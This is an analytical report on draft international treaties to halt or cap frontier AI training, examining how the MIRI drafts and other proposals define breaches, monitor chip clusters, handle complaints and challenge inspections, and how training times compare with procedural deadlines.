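# How draft treaties to halt or cap frontier AI training would find a breach and respond to it

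## The draft treaties and who wrote them

Since 2023 a few research institutes and campaign groups have published draft treaties that would stop the training of more powerful AI systems worldwide, or cap the amount of computation anyone may use for it. Training produces an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numerical parameters, over weeks or months, until the model performs well. Frontier training means the largest and most capable runs at a given time. The drafters fear that larger runs will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people at all mental tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Some of the texts are complete treaties with numbered articles, and others are a page or two of policy demands. All of them prohibit something, and a prohibition between states has little value without some account of what happens when a state breaks it.

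### The two MIRI drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, produced the two most detailed texts. The first is a companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction if developers reached it with anything like current techniques. The text appears on the book's website as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and its formal title is the Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence (here, "the MIRI book draft"). It has full articles, most of them with notes on the drafters' reasons and on precedents in older treaties. Member states may not develop or deploy superintelligence, must prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so, and must forbid activities that "materially advance toward" it. An International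 Superintelligence Agency would run the system through a conference of all members, an Executive Council of 15 states and a Technical Secretariat. The drafters took this structure and the names of its bodies from the organisation that administers the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

The second text, the MIRI agreement, dates from November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defends the idea at length and sets out the agreement's fifteen articles in an appendix. All four authors belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Aaron Scher had presented an earlier version in August 2025, before the book came out, in a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Whole passages of the two MIRI texts match almost word for word. Both prohibit the largest training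 runs, put smaller ones under supervision and restrict research that would make powerful AI cheaper to build.

The two drafts differ on who governs. The agreement has an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, and a body of experts called the Coalition Technical Body. Other countries join the coalition without necessarily getting a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect geopolitical realities, and that a text is easier to adapt when fewer states have to consent to a change. A smaller difference is that each party "shall not develop" superintelligence in the book draft but "does not develop" it in the agreement. This may be only a matter of style, but treaty drafters ordinarily use "shall" to mark a binding duty.

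### The conditional treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, wants a treaty that would pause development of an AI model only if the model were found to pose an unacceptable risk. The idea first appeared in a TIME essay shortly after the 2024 US election. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) then set it out as a list of provisions at the end of a literature review, so it is a policy outline without treaty articles. Any developer whose model exceeded a threshold of training computation would have to submit to audits. The auditors would include AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced systems for dangerous capabilities. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that the model's development paused. The institutes would form an international network with no central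 council, and would also set the computation threshold. The TIME essay suggested that an acceptable risk of losing control of the model might be below about 0.002% a year, which it described as the standard for nuclear reactors.

The condition was a concession. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a forum post that accompanied the essay, points out that many people find an immediate worldwide pause politically unpalatable, since human-level AI may still be a long way off and current systems do a lot of good. The concession makes everything depend on the institutes' judgement, and Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe the testing of AI models as an immature science.

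### The compute-cap treaty and the campaign blueprints

Miotti (2023) offered a complete treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, two years before MIRI did. Andrea Miotti was then at Conjecture, an AI company in London; Scholefield and colleagues credit Akash Wasil as co-author. The draft, titled the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, has fourteen articles. Member states would ban the development, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of computation, for both civilian and military purposes, and would ban human-level AI as such. The draft creates no agency to enforce these bans, but member states would promise to negotiate one in good faith.

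Miotti drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and on the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Tolga Bilge proposed in 2023. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's treaty would allow only a single Joint AI Safety Laboratory to carry out large training runs, and would set a higher limit that even the laboratory could not exceed. The laboratory would also research how to make AI safe.

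Bilge and Miotti then joined Dave Kasten and James Newport to write *A Narrow Path* (2024) for ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti directs. The plan has three phases. Phase 0 is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, largely through laws and institutions that individual countries should introduce at once. Phase 1 sets up international institutions so that the ban survives rivalry between states, and Phase 2 focuses on the science of AI that stays under human control. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an outside commentary, treats the plan as a treaty proposal, which is a generous reading because the international institutions come only after the national measures.

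PauseAI (2024), a protest movement, wrote the shortest text, a web page last revised on 9 October 2024. It would prohibit training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, unless someone can guarantee their safety. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign. An agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, would approve new training runs and model releases.

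The seven texts are not fully independent of one another. MIRI produced two, Miotti and Bilge each contributed to two, and Scholefield and colleagues thank Bilge for his comments. Where several drafts contain the same mechanism, one group may have borrowed it from another.

### Where the texts stand in 2026

Work in 2026 has mostly refined or discussed these drafts. In May MIRI published an informal digest of its agreement. A conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), followed in July under the original title. It contains the argument but not the treaty articles, which are in the appendix to the 2025 text. Also in July, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors called for a deal between all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Their essay contains no treaty language.

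Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end, a question earlier work had mostly left aside. He finds that writers on the subject expect breaches to be handled either through the usual remedies, such as sanctions and referral to the UN Security Council, or through a technical arrangement in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can shut it down. Finke plans for the case where the keys do not exist. In that case, he thinks, a great power's main reason to comply is that a violation would damage its reputation.

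None of the drafters claims to have written a treaty that is ready to sign. The MIRI book draft begins, "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law." In both MIRI texts, the drafters describe their work as an illustrative example, call many of the numbers guesses, and leave much of the detail to annexes that nobody has written yet. Miotti hopes his draft will be a useful template. A gap in one of these texts may therefore be deliberate or just unfinished work, and readers often can't tell which.

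No government appears to have put forward a draft treaty of this kind. In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to something much narrower, a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for incidents, according to the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-November they were still developing the channel and also planned to compare methods for testing advanced models. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought incident notification was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance.

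MIRI's *Summary* sketches a possible sequence of steps for governments. A secure line between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs come in the same early stage, one stage before negotiations on verifiable limits. The September statements promise the secure line but don't mention advance notice.

### Why training can be policed

Such an agreement makes sense only if states can tell whether one of them is training a forbidden model. Software is hard to monitor, so the drafts rely on tracking hardware. Developers train frontier models on thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC needs, as MIRI notes. Governments can therefore follow chips from the factory and look for large collections of them through sales records,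 electricity use and informants.

Two units recur throughout the drafts. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of such steps. An H100-equivalent measures speed: it is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which the MIRI drafts put at 990 trillion operations a second. (The drafts do not count steps identically. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while MIRI uses 16-bit equivalents or the raw total, whichever is higher.)

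Both MIRI drafts require monitoring of any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, a "covered chip cluster". Someone who stays within that limit can own a useful machine but can't train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in any reasonable time. By the estimate MIRI cites, GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would need 10²⁵ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴), or about 10¹⁰ seconds, to do that much computation, which is some 320 years. If chips reach half their top speed in practice, as Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, a developer would need about 2,300 H100s to finish in a hundred days. Sixteen H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would take 40 years at the same speed.

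This holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of 81, and the sixteen chips could produce a model as able as the original in about six months. Both MIRI drafts therefore restrict research. Without those restrictions, the monitoring limit would have to fall every year until it covered ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring these would be feasible and think it would be undesirable.

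### Members, outsiders and the parts of a breach clause

A state that has joined a treaty is a party to it, and a state that never joined or has left is a non-party. Under international law, a treaty generally places no duties on a non-party without its consent. The MIRI drafts would nevertheless allow only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. They would also require parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development in non-party states. MIRI's reason is that a single superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so an agreement that covered most of the world would still fail.

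Suppose one party's satellites pick up what looks like an undeclared data centre on another's territory. The treaty must first specify who may make an allegation, and to whom. It then needs a way to get evidence, since a warehouse full of AI chips looks much like one full of ordinary servers from above, and the accused state controls access to the building. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach, by a known procedure and soon enough for a response to be useful. There also has to be a response, whether that is more inspectors, sanctions, the loss of chips or an attack on the building. The MIRI drafts cover these steps in three articles, on information and inspections, on disputes, and on "Protective Actions". Miotti's article on disputes is a single sentence directing the states concerned to consult each other and settle the matter peacefully.

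## What counts as a breach

Neither MIRI draft has an article that defines a violation, so a party that suspects another of hiding a data centre has to name the rule the other has broken. Article X gives examples of what a whistleblower might report, such as concealed chips, prohibited training and false declarations. The duties these acts would breach are spread over Articles I and IV to X, and how much an accuser would have to prove depends on the wording of each duty.

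### The obligations

The main duties in the MIRI agreement have close counterparts in the MIRI book draft, with a few differences that could decide a case.

| Subject | MIRI agreement | MIRI book draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Same |
| Further training of an existing model | No run above 10²³ FLOP | Same |
| Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Report; 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval |
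| Chip clusters | Declare within 120 days and update the register every 90 days | Same |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and approval before the move | 14 days' notice and a chance for inspectors to observe |
| Research | No banned research; restrictions cover work that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or undermine verification | No banned research; restrictions cover any gain in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods |
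| Monitoring | No interference with other parties' surveillance and no deliberate concealment | Same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation and no unauthorised disclosure of their identity | Same |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by present standards. Training GPT-4 took at least ten times as much, so repeating that run in 2026 would break the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. They write that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Confident estimates exist for only some models because developers publish so little about their training. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous with current algorithms, and left a margin for better ones. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil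 had used the same figure as the point above which only a multinational consortium would be allowed to develop models.

The drafts allow models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, many of which are freely downloadable and could not be recalled. But they limit post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training, and they count any later training of a pre-agreement model as post-training. A company could therefore keep running an old model but could not resume training it on a large scale.

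Both drafts apply their limits to a "training run", but neither definition includes a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. By the drafters' estimate, 16 H100s, the most that anyone may own unmonitored, need 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP if they use fast 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed. A developer could do a hundred runs just short of that threshold in two years and put almost 10²⁴ FLOP into one model without telling anybody. All of these runs would be lawful if counted separately, but together they would exceed the reporting threshold nearly a hundredfold.

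For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI agreement is much stricter than the MIRI book draft. Under the agreement, inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the training facility, and either side can refuse permission. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list, so a run that has permission can still break the rules if it uses any other technique. Under the book draft, a party that reports a run and hears nothing for 30 days may begin, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. The draft's notes describe this as reporting without approval, but its articles are stricter than that, since they let the agency deny a run if its staff don't get enough access to the data.

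Both texts use computing speed to decide whether a chip cluster is large enough to declare, but the MIRI agreement also counts memory, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, to prevent developers from splitting a forbidden run among many small sites. A set of slow chips with a lot of memory could therefore breach the agreement if undeclared but be legal under the book draft. Under both texts, chip sales and transfers normally get approval only if they go to other parties. A party also commits a breach if it destroys AI chips without supervision, even broken ones.

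Only two acts are expressly described as violations: mistreating a whistleblower and revealing a protected identity without authorisation. For anything else, including the examples in Article X, the council has to identify a duty that a party has not met. The drafts also do not grade violations by seriousness. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its council recommend remedies such as sanctions where prohibited activities may do "serious damage" to the treaty's purpose. They adopted this power without that condition. A party is therefore exposed to the same range of responses for submitting a chip register a week late as for conducting a secret training run.

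### The presumption of aim

Under Article II of the MIRI agreement, AI development that violates the limits in Article IV without the technical body's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The book draft has nearly the same sentence. The technical body may authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and the presumption does not apply to runs it has authorised.

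Suppose a group of hospitals trains a model of protein structures with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody has applied for an exemption. The drafts define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the presumption, someone who accuses the hospitals or their government of wanting to build such an AI has to prove only the amount of computation and the lack of permission, and doesn't have to produce evidence of that aim.

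It is unclear whether the hospitals' government could then rebut the charge, because the clause has no wording such as "unless the party shows otherwise". If it could, the burden of proof would shift to that government, which would have to prove what it was not trying to do. If it could not, the model's purpose would be legally irrelevant and the protein data would make no difference.

There is a decent argument for some presumption of this kind. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict an AI's abilities before it is trained, so neither an inspector nor the developer can infer a run's aim from its expected abilities. They also want to prevent superintelligence from being built by accident, in which case there would be no aim to discover. These reasons are persuasive for a run at a hundred times the limit but much weaker for a 5% overrun caused by a counting error,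 and the clause applies equally to both.

The presumption that an unauthorised run above the limit is aimed at superintelligence affects other articles. Article I forbids parties to "seek to develop" superintelligence, so such a run breaches the treaty's most basic promise as well as its numerical limit. Article XII permits Protective Actions, MIRI's term for sabotage, seizure or military force, where there is credible evidence of activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI". Under the presumption, credible evidence of the run would meet that test. Article XV applies a similar test to a state that has withdrawn, but the presumption may not carry over, because it depends on a violation of the limits, which no longer bind a former party.

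The presumption may cover minor breaches, yet it misses some serious ones. Article IV contains both the outright prohibitions and the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. If that threshold is one of "the limits described in Article IV", then an unreported run of 2 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in about two weeks, is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. Hidden hardware comes under Article V, so the presumption doesn't apply to a government that conceals 50,000 chips and leaves no trace of any training. An accuser would have to establish the government's aim in some other way, even though concealment on that scale is much stronger evidence of intent than a failure to file a report.

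### States and companies

Private companies carry out most frontier training, but only states can be parties to the agreement, so a company can't breach it. Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it. But the state is responsible if it fails to do what it promised about companies, so what counts as a breach depends heavily on the verb in each promise.

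In Article IV of the MIRI agreement, each party agrees to ban training above the limits, not to conduct it, and not to permit it within its jurisdiction. If a government has passed the ban, enforces it seriously and doesn't know about a secret run, it isn't clear that the government has permitted the run. Articles I and VIII are stricter because each party "prohibits and prevents" the forbidden activity. If a company carries out that activity in secret, its government has failed to prevent it, however hard it tried.

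Article V contains both standards. Each party "ensures" that all covered clusters are in declared facilities, and a paragraph later it promises "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and gathering of chips. If a start-up bought twenty H100s from different dealers and connected them in an office, the government could have made every reasonable effort to watch the market and still have failed to ensure that the cluster was declared. The drafts don't say which standard prevails, and an accuser would naturally cite the stricter one.

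Research can involve several governments. In the drafters' example, a company in one country employs someone in another to operate chips in a third. Parties may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, or provide chips for it. The drafters wrote this list so that each of the three governments would be responsible for the part on its territory.

Article IX obliges each party to set penalties in domestic law that deter people and organisations from restricted research. But Protective Actions may be directed at "a State or other actor", so other parties could act against a rogue company's data centre even if the host government has broken no rule.

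### A party that reports itself

Governments will sometimes be the first to find an illegal run. Article IV(2)(g) of the MIRI agreement requires a party that discovers a run above the thresholds, through its own checks or otherwise, to report it to the technical body and halt it if it is still going. The run may resume only if the technical body approves. The MIRI book draft has the same rule in slightly shorter form.

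Neither text specifies whether a prompt report cures the breach. The provision for resuming suggests some forgiveness, because the technical body could make the rest of the run lawful. But Article XI, which lists the council's possible responses, does not exempt a party that came forward. A report also does not undo the presumption of aim, since nobody had authorised the run at the time.

Both answers create bad incentives. If reporting cures nothing, a government that finds an illegal run must supply the evidence against itself, so it may prefer to shut the project down quietly and hope that no whistleblower talks. If reporting cures everything, a government could tolerate a project until discovery seemed likely and then announce it. It might even keep the model, because Article IV(2)(g) does not require anyone to delete it or hand it over. Once a run has finished, the only duty left is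 to report it. The clause also sets no deadline, although the complaint procedure in Article XI has deadlines measured in hours and days.

The most sensible reading judges the government's conduct separately from the company's. A government that discovers a company's training run, stops it and reports it has arguably kept its promise not to permit such training. A government that reports a run by its own military laboratory has conducted the training itself, so the report could at most count in its favour when the council chooses a response. The drafters could settle this in a sentence or two, along with a deadline and a rule about the model.

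### Limits that move

Under Article III of both drafts, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the council's approval. Approval requires a majority in the MIRI book draft and the agreement of both the United States and China in the MIRI agreement.

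A company might be halfway through an approved run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP when the Director-General lowers the limit to 5 × 10²³. Neither draft has a transitional rule. A state can ordinarily breach only an obligation that binds it at the time, so the training done before the change stays lawful. Continuing past the new limit could be a breach, because Article IV forbids a party to "conduct" runs above the thresholds and the run is still under way. The earlier written approval should at least protect the company's government from the presumption of aim, because the technical body explicitly authorised the run. The technical body could avoid the problem by ordering a pause, which it may do if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour.

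Smaller developers would be more exposed. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission, so if the Director-General cut that threshold to 10²¹, some runs already under way would immediately be both unauthorised and over a limit. Changing the definition of a cluster would have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible future limit, which would leave the owner of ten H100s with an undeclared cluster. The 120-day period for declaring clusters starts when the agreement takes effect, so it could have expired years before the change. The drafts also do not settle whether a breach committed under an emergency change still counts if the council lets that change lapse after thirty days.

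### Numbers and judgements

The drafters prefer numerical limits because they leave less to argue about. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The drafters would rather limit training by what the resulting AI can do, as the conditional treaty tries to, but they regard the amount of computation as the available proxy for this.

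Showing that a run broke a numerical limit still requires evidence. An observer who learned only that 1,000 H100s had run for twenty days could not tell whether the run was over the limit. The chips would have done 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full 16-bit speed, which is over it, or 8.6 × 10²³ at half speed, which is under it. But the observer could be confident that the run, if it was training at all, far exceeded the 10²² threshold and had to be reported. For a hidden project, failure to report will often be the easiest breach to prove.

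Qualitative limits are harder to apply. The MIRI agreement restricts research that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation required. Experts could disagree about whether a new training method does either, and they might not know until someone had tried it at scale. A division of the technical body interprets these terms and may change them, so researchers could learn that their work was restricted only after doing it. The book draft's wording covers any improvement in capability or efficiency. That is easier to apply, but it would also restrict much ordinary computer science.

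The broadest phrase is in Article I, where parties promise not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. The words that follow, "as described in this Agreement", probably tie the phrase to the specific prohibitions in later articles. A council would have a weak case for finding a breach if it relied on Article I alone and could not identify a forbidden training run, cluster or research project.

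But a limit on computation can miss gains from better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. After another advance of that size, a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP would match one of about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with older methods. The older run would use more computation than any of the three models they list, but the new one would still be under the limit. Under the agreement, inspectors could object that the new method was not on the approved list, which is a yes-or-no question. The book draft has no such list, so an accuser would have to show that someone had done restricted research to find the method.

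## From complaint to inspection, and how long it takes

Any party to either MIRI draft may complain about any other. Article XI covers ambiguous situations as well as suspected violations, so a government can raise a concern before it is sure anyone has broken a rule. It can also complain that another party has misused force. The procedure borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention and is nearly identical in the two drafts, except for the vote to send inspectors to a site.

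### The steps of a complaint

The complaining party notifies the accused party, the Director-General and the Executive Council of its concern. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to provide a clarification. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining party may ask the council to help. The council then shares any relevant information it has, and it may have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The complaining party may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

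If the council calls for an inspection, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. During that time, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Inspectors may tell the council only what is relevant to the agreement, because a data centre can hold military or commercial secrets unrelated to training.

The five days presumably run from the notice, but if they ran from the acknowledgement, the accused party could take six and a half days. Nothing happens automatically if it misses either deadline. Neither draft specifies who judges whether a clarification is good enough, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* lets the state that requested the clarification decide.

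A bigger problem is that the complaint gives the accused advance warning. Searches of departing vehicles begin only once the council has called for an inspection, which may be five days or more after the notice. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which a government would struggle to truck away under satellite surveillance. But staff could copy a trained model, which is just a file, to another site and wipe the machines well before the five days were up. Inspectors would then find undeclared chips but perhaps no trace of what they had computed.

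The complaining party may not have to wait for a clarification. Article X lets parties request an inspection if they have credible information about dangerous AI activities, and it doesn't require them to seek a clarification first. The accused government could object that Article XI treats an inspection as the next step after a failed clarification. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents this objection by encouraging states to talk first while expressly preserving their right to request an inspection. The MIRI drafts could do the same with one added sentence.

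### Where the evidence comes from

The technical body has no intelligence service of its own. The drafters thought that a service strong enough to reassure every state would be unprecedented, and they expected governments to watch one another anyway. Most evidence about a hidden site would therefore come from a party's "national technical means", the arms-control term for satellites, aircraft, intercepted signals and similar tools.

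Larger clusters are easier to find. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, 10,000 need 7 and 1,000 need 0.7, before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Even a large site may be hard to identify from above, since aluminium smelters and desalination plants have comparable power lines. Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

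Chip registers can point to a breach when they don't match sales records. Each party lists the location, type and quantity of the chips in its covered clusters, with serial numbers where they exist. If sales records from chip and server makers show that a country's buyers received 60,000 chips and its register lists 50,000, the government would need to explain the difference. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified state project will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. A discrepancy may take up to 90 days to appear, though, because that is how often parties update their registers.

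Whistleblowers can report details that satellites can't detect, such as what the chips are computing. Both drafts protect contractors, suppliers, officials and relatives as well as employees. They void any non-disclosure agreement that would silence these people, and they oblige parties to offer them asylum and safe travel documents. Neither draft offers a reward. The drafters considered one but noted that it might look like paying citizens to betray their own country.

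Article X of the MIRI agreement has conflicting rules on whistleblowers. It requires the technical body to protect a whistleblower's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. If an engineer reported a secret Chinese project to the technical body, the report might therefore go to the Chinese government, and a report on a secret American project might likewise go to the US government. Reporting to another party's government, which the article also allows, would be safer. The MIRI book draft gives no state this privileged access.

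Continuous monitoring of the chips at a declared site should reveal a forbidden run without a complaint. The monitoring uses inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and the technical body can rerun a declared job to check that the operator described it truthfully. Complaints and challenge inspections matter mainly for undeclared sites.

### Who can stop an inspection

Under the MIRI book draft, a challenge inspection needs a majority of the 15-member council. That is presumably eight votes, but it could be as few as six if a majority of those present is enough, since the quorum is ten. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, so the council could send inspectors to any of them over its objection.

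The MIRI agreement requires consensus, so the United States and China can each block any inspection of their own territory. Scher and colleagues identify these two countries as the centres of frontier AI development, so the inspections are weakest where a secret project would be most dangerous. The drafters rely partly on the two governments' own verification efforts and on monitoring at declared sites, which needs no vote. A veto would also look bad, but it would leave the accuser with no way to test its suspicion.

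Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Preparations begin as soon as a state submits a valid request. The council then has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, which takes a vote of three quarters of all its members. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its point of entry, such as an airport, although the inspectors may need much longer to get into the building.

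Both MIRI drafts describe their challenge inspections as modelled on the Convention's, and their notes quote the right to request one. The notes on Article X don't explain why the drafters reversed the vote. Under the Convention's three-quarters rule, 12 members of a 15-member council would have to vote against an inspection to stop it. If the accuser and the accused both had seats, only 13 members could vote. On the two-member council, the same rule would make inspections unstoppable whenever either the United States or China accused the other, because neither could vote. Perhaps the drafters doubted that either government would sign such a text.

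Both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must also accept the inspectors. The technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent an argument over every name. But neither draft forbids the inspected party to withdraw its approval once the council has called for an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General designates the team. The inspected state may refuse an observer sent by the state that requested the inspection, but the final report then records the refusal.

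Finally, both drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory, or one every 18 days on average. If a hidden cluster were in one of 200 suspicious buildings in a country, and intelligence officers had no way to rank them, 20 inspections would give a 10% chance of finding it within the year. The government could lower that chance by putting up decoys. The council can raise the limit, but under the MIRI agreement this again requires consensus, so the United States or China could block additional inspections of its own territory.

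One reason for some limit is that a hostile state might use inspections to harass a rival or look around its military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this mostly after an inspection, when its council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

### A procedure that no state has used

As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, so experience can't show how well these inspections work. The Convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), reports this in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

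States have suspected several breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Over the past decade the OPCW has sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, but none of these was a challenge inspection. A US-led coalition carried out airstrikes against Syria in April 2018, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) accuses Russia of habitually using prohibited chemicals. It also mentions reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan and calls on the Sudanese government to release the findings of its own investigation.

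The Convention makes inspections so hard to stop that the voting rule can't explain this reluctance. Governments may have feared that finding nothing would clear the accused, or that they would have to reveal how they knew where to look. Both fears would apply to hidden chips, and might be stronger, since an operator can erase a computer's records more easily than a chemist can remove every trace of a nerve agent.

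As one possible remedy, the MIRI drafts let their councils propose an inspection based on analysis by the technical body's Information Consolidation division, so no government has to make the accusation in its own name. The OPCW's technical staff cannot start an investigation on their own (OPCW, 2025). The remedy is weaker in the MIRI agreement, because the two governments on the council would still have to agree. There would also be no requesting party to approve the inspectors, and the draft doesn't specify who would approve them instead.

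Travel could also cause delays. By the end of May 2025, according to the OPCW, 51 of the Convention's 193 member states had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use. Twenty states, possibly including some of those 51, had not given adequate information about visas. Only 51 states had issued permanent clearance numbers for unscheduled aircraft. The Convention, which had been in force for 28 years, requires states to make all of these arrangements.

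The MIRI agreement suggests that inspectors should be able to reach declared clusters within 12 hours from an international airport. A hidden site could be anywhere, including somewhere that takes longer to reach. The 24-hour rule obliges the host state to let inspectors in, but they still have to get there in time.

### Training time against procedure time

The drafters estimate that the 16 H100s that reach the reporting threshold in 7.3 days would take 2 years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The figures below scale that estimate in proportion to the number of chips, again with 8-bit arithmetic at half speed. The six-day column is the sum of the five days for a clarification and the 24 hours for access, and includes no time for the council to decide.

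| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP completed in 36 hours | FLOP completed in 6 days | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10²¹ | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²³ | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 58 days |

Even if a complaint arrived at the moment a run began, a violator with 10,000 chips would cross the limit eight hours before the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging the complaint. A violator with 100,000 chips would cross it in about three hours and, by that deadline, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training run. About 7,800 chips are enough to reach the limit by the acknowledgement deadline, and about 2,300 are enough to reach it by the deadline for clarification.

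Further training of an existing model needs even less time, because the limit for such training is 10²³ FLOP. A thousand chips would reach it in 28 hours.

These figures somewhat understate how long a violator would need. Large clusters tend to lose efficiency as they grow, and 16-bit arithmetic would double every training time in the table. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then cross the limit after 56 hours, which is past the deadline for acknowledgement but still well before the deadline for clarification.

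A complaint also doesn't stop the suspected training run, because neither draft's procedure obliges the accused party to switch off the suspected chips while the council considers the case. The MIRI agreement requires chips to stay off if the technical body can't verify how their owner is using them, but this rule is of little use against a site whose existence the host government denies.

However, the limit includes a safety margin, so a run that crosses it won't necessarily produce a dangerous model. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit, would take 100,000 H100s about 58 days. If a model became dangerous only at around that size, the procedure might well be fast enough. If the council decided at once, a complaint on the tenth day could bring inspectors to the site by the sixteenth, with six weeks of training left.

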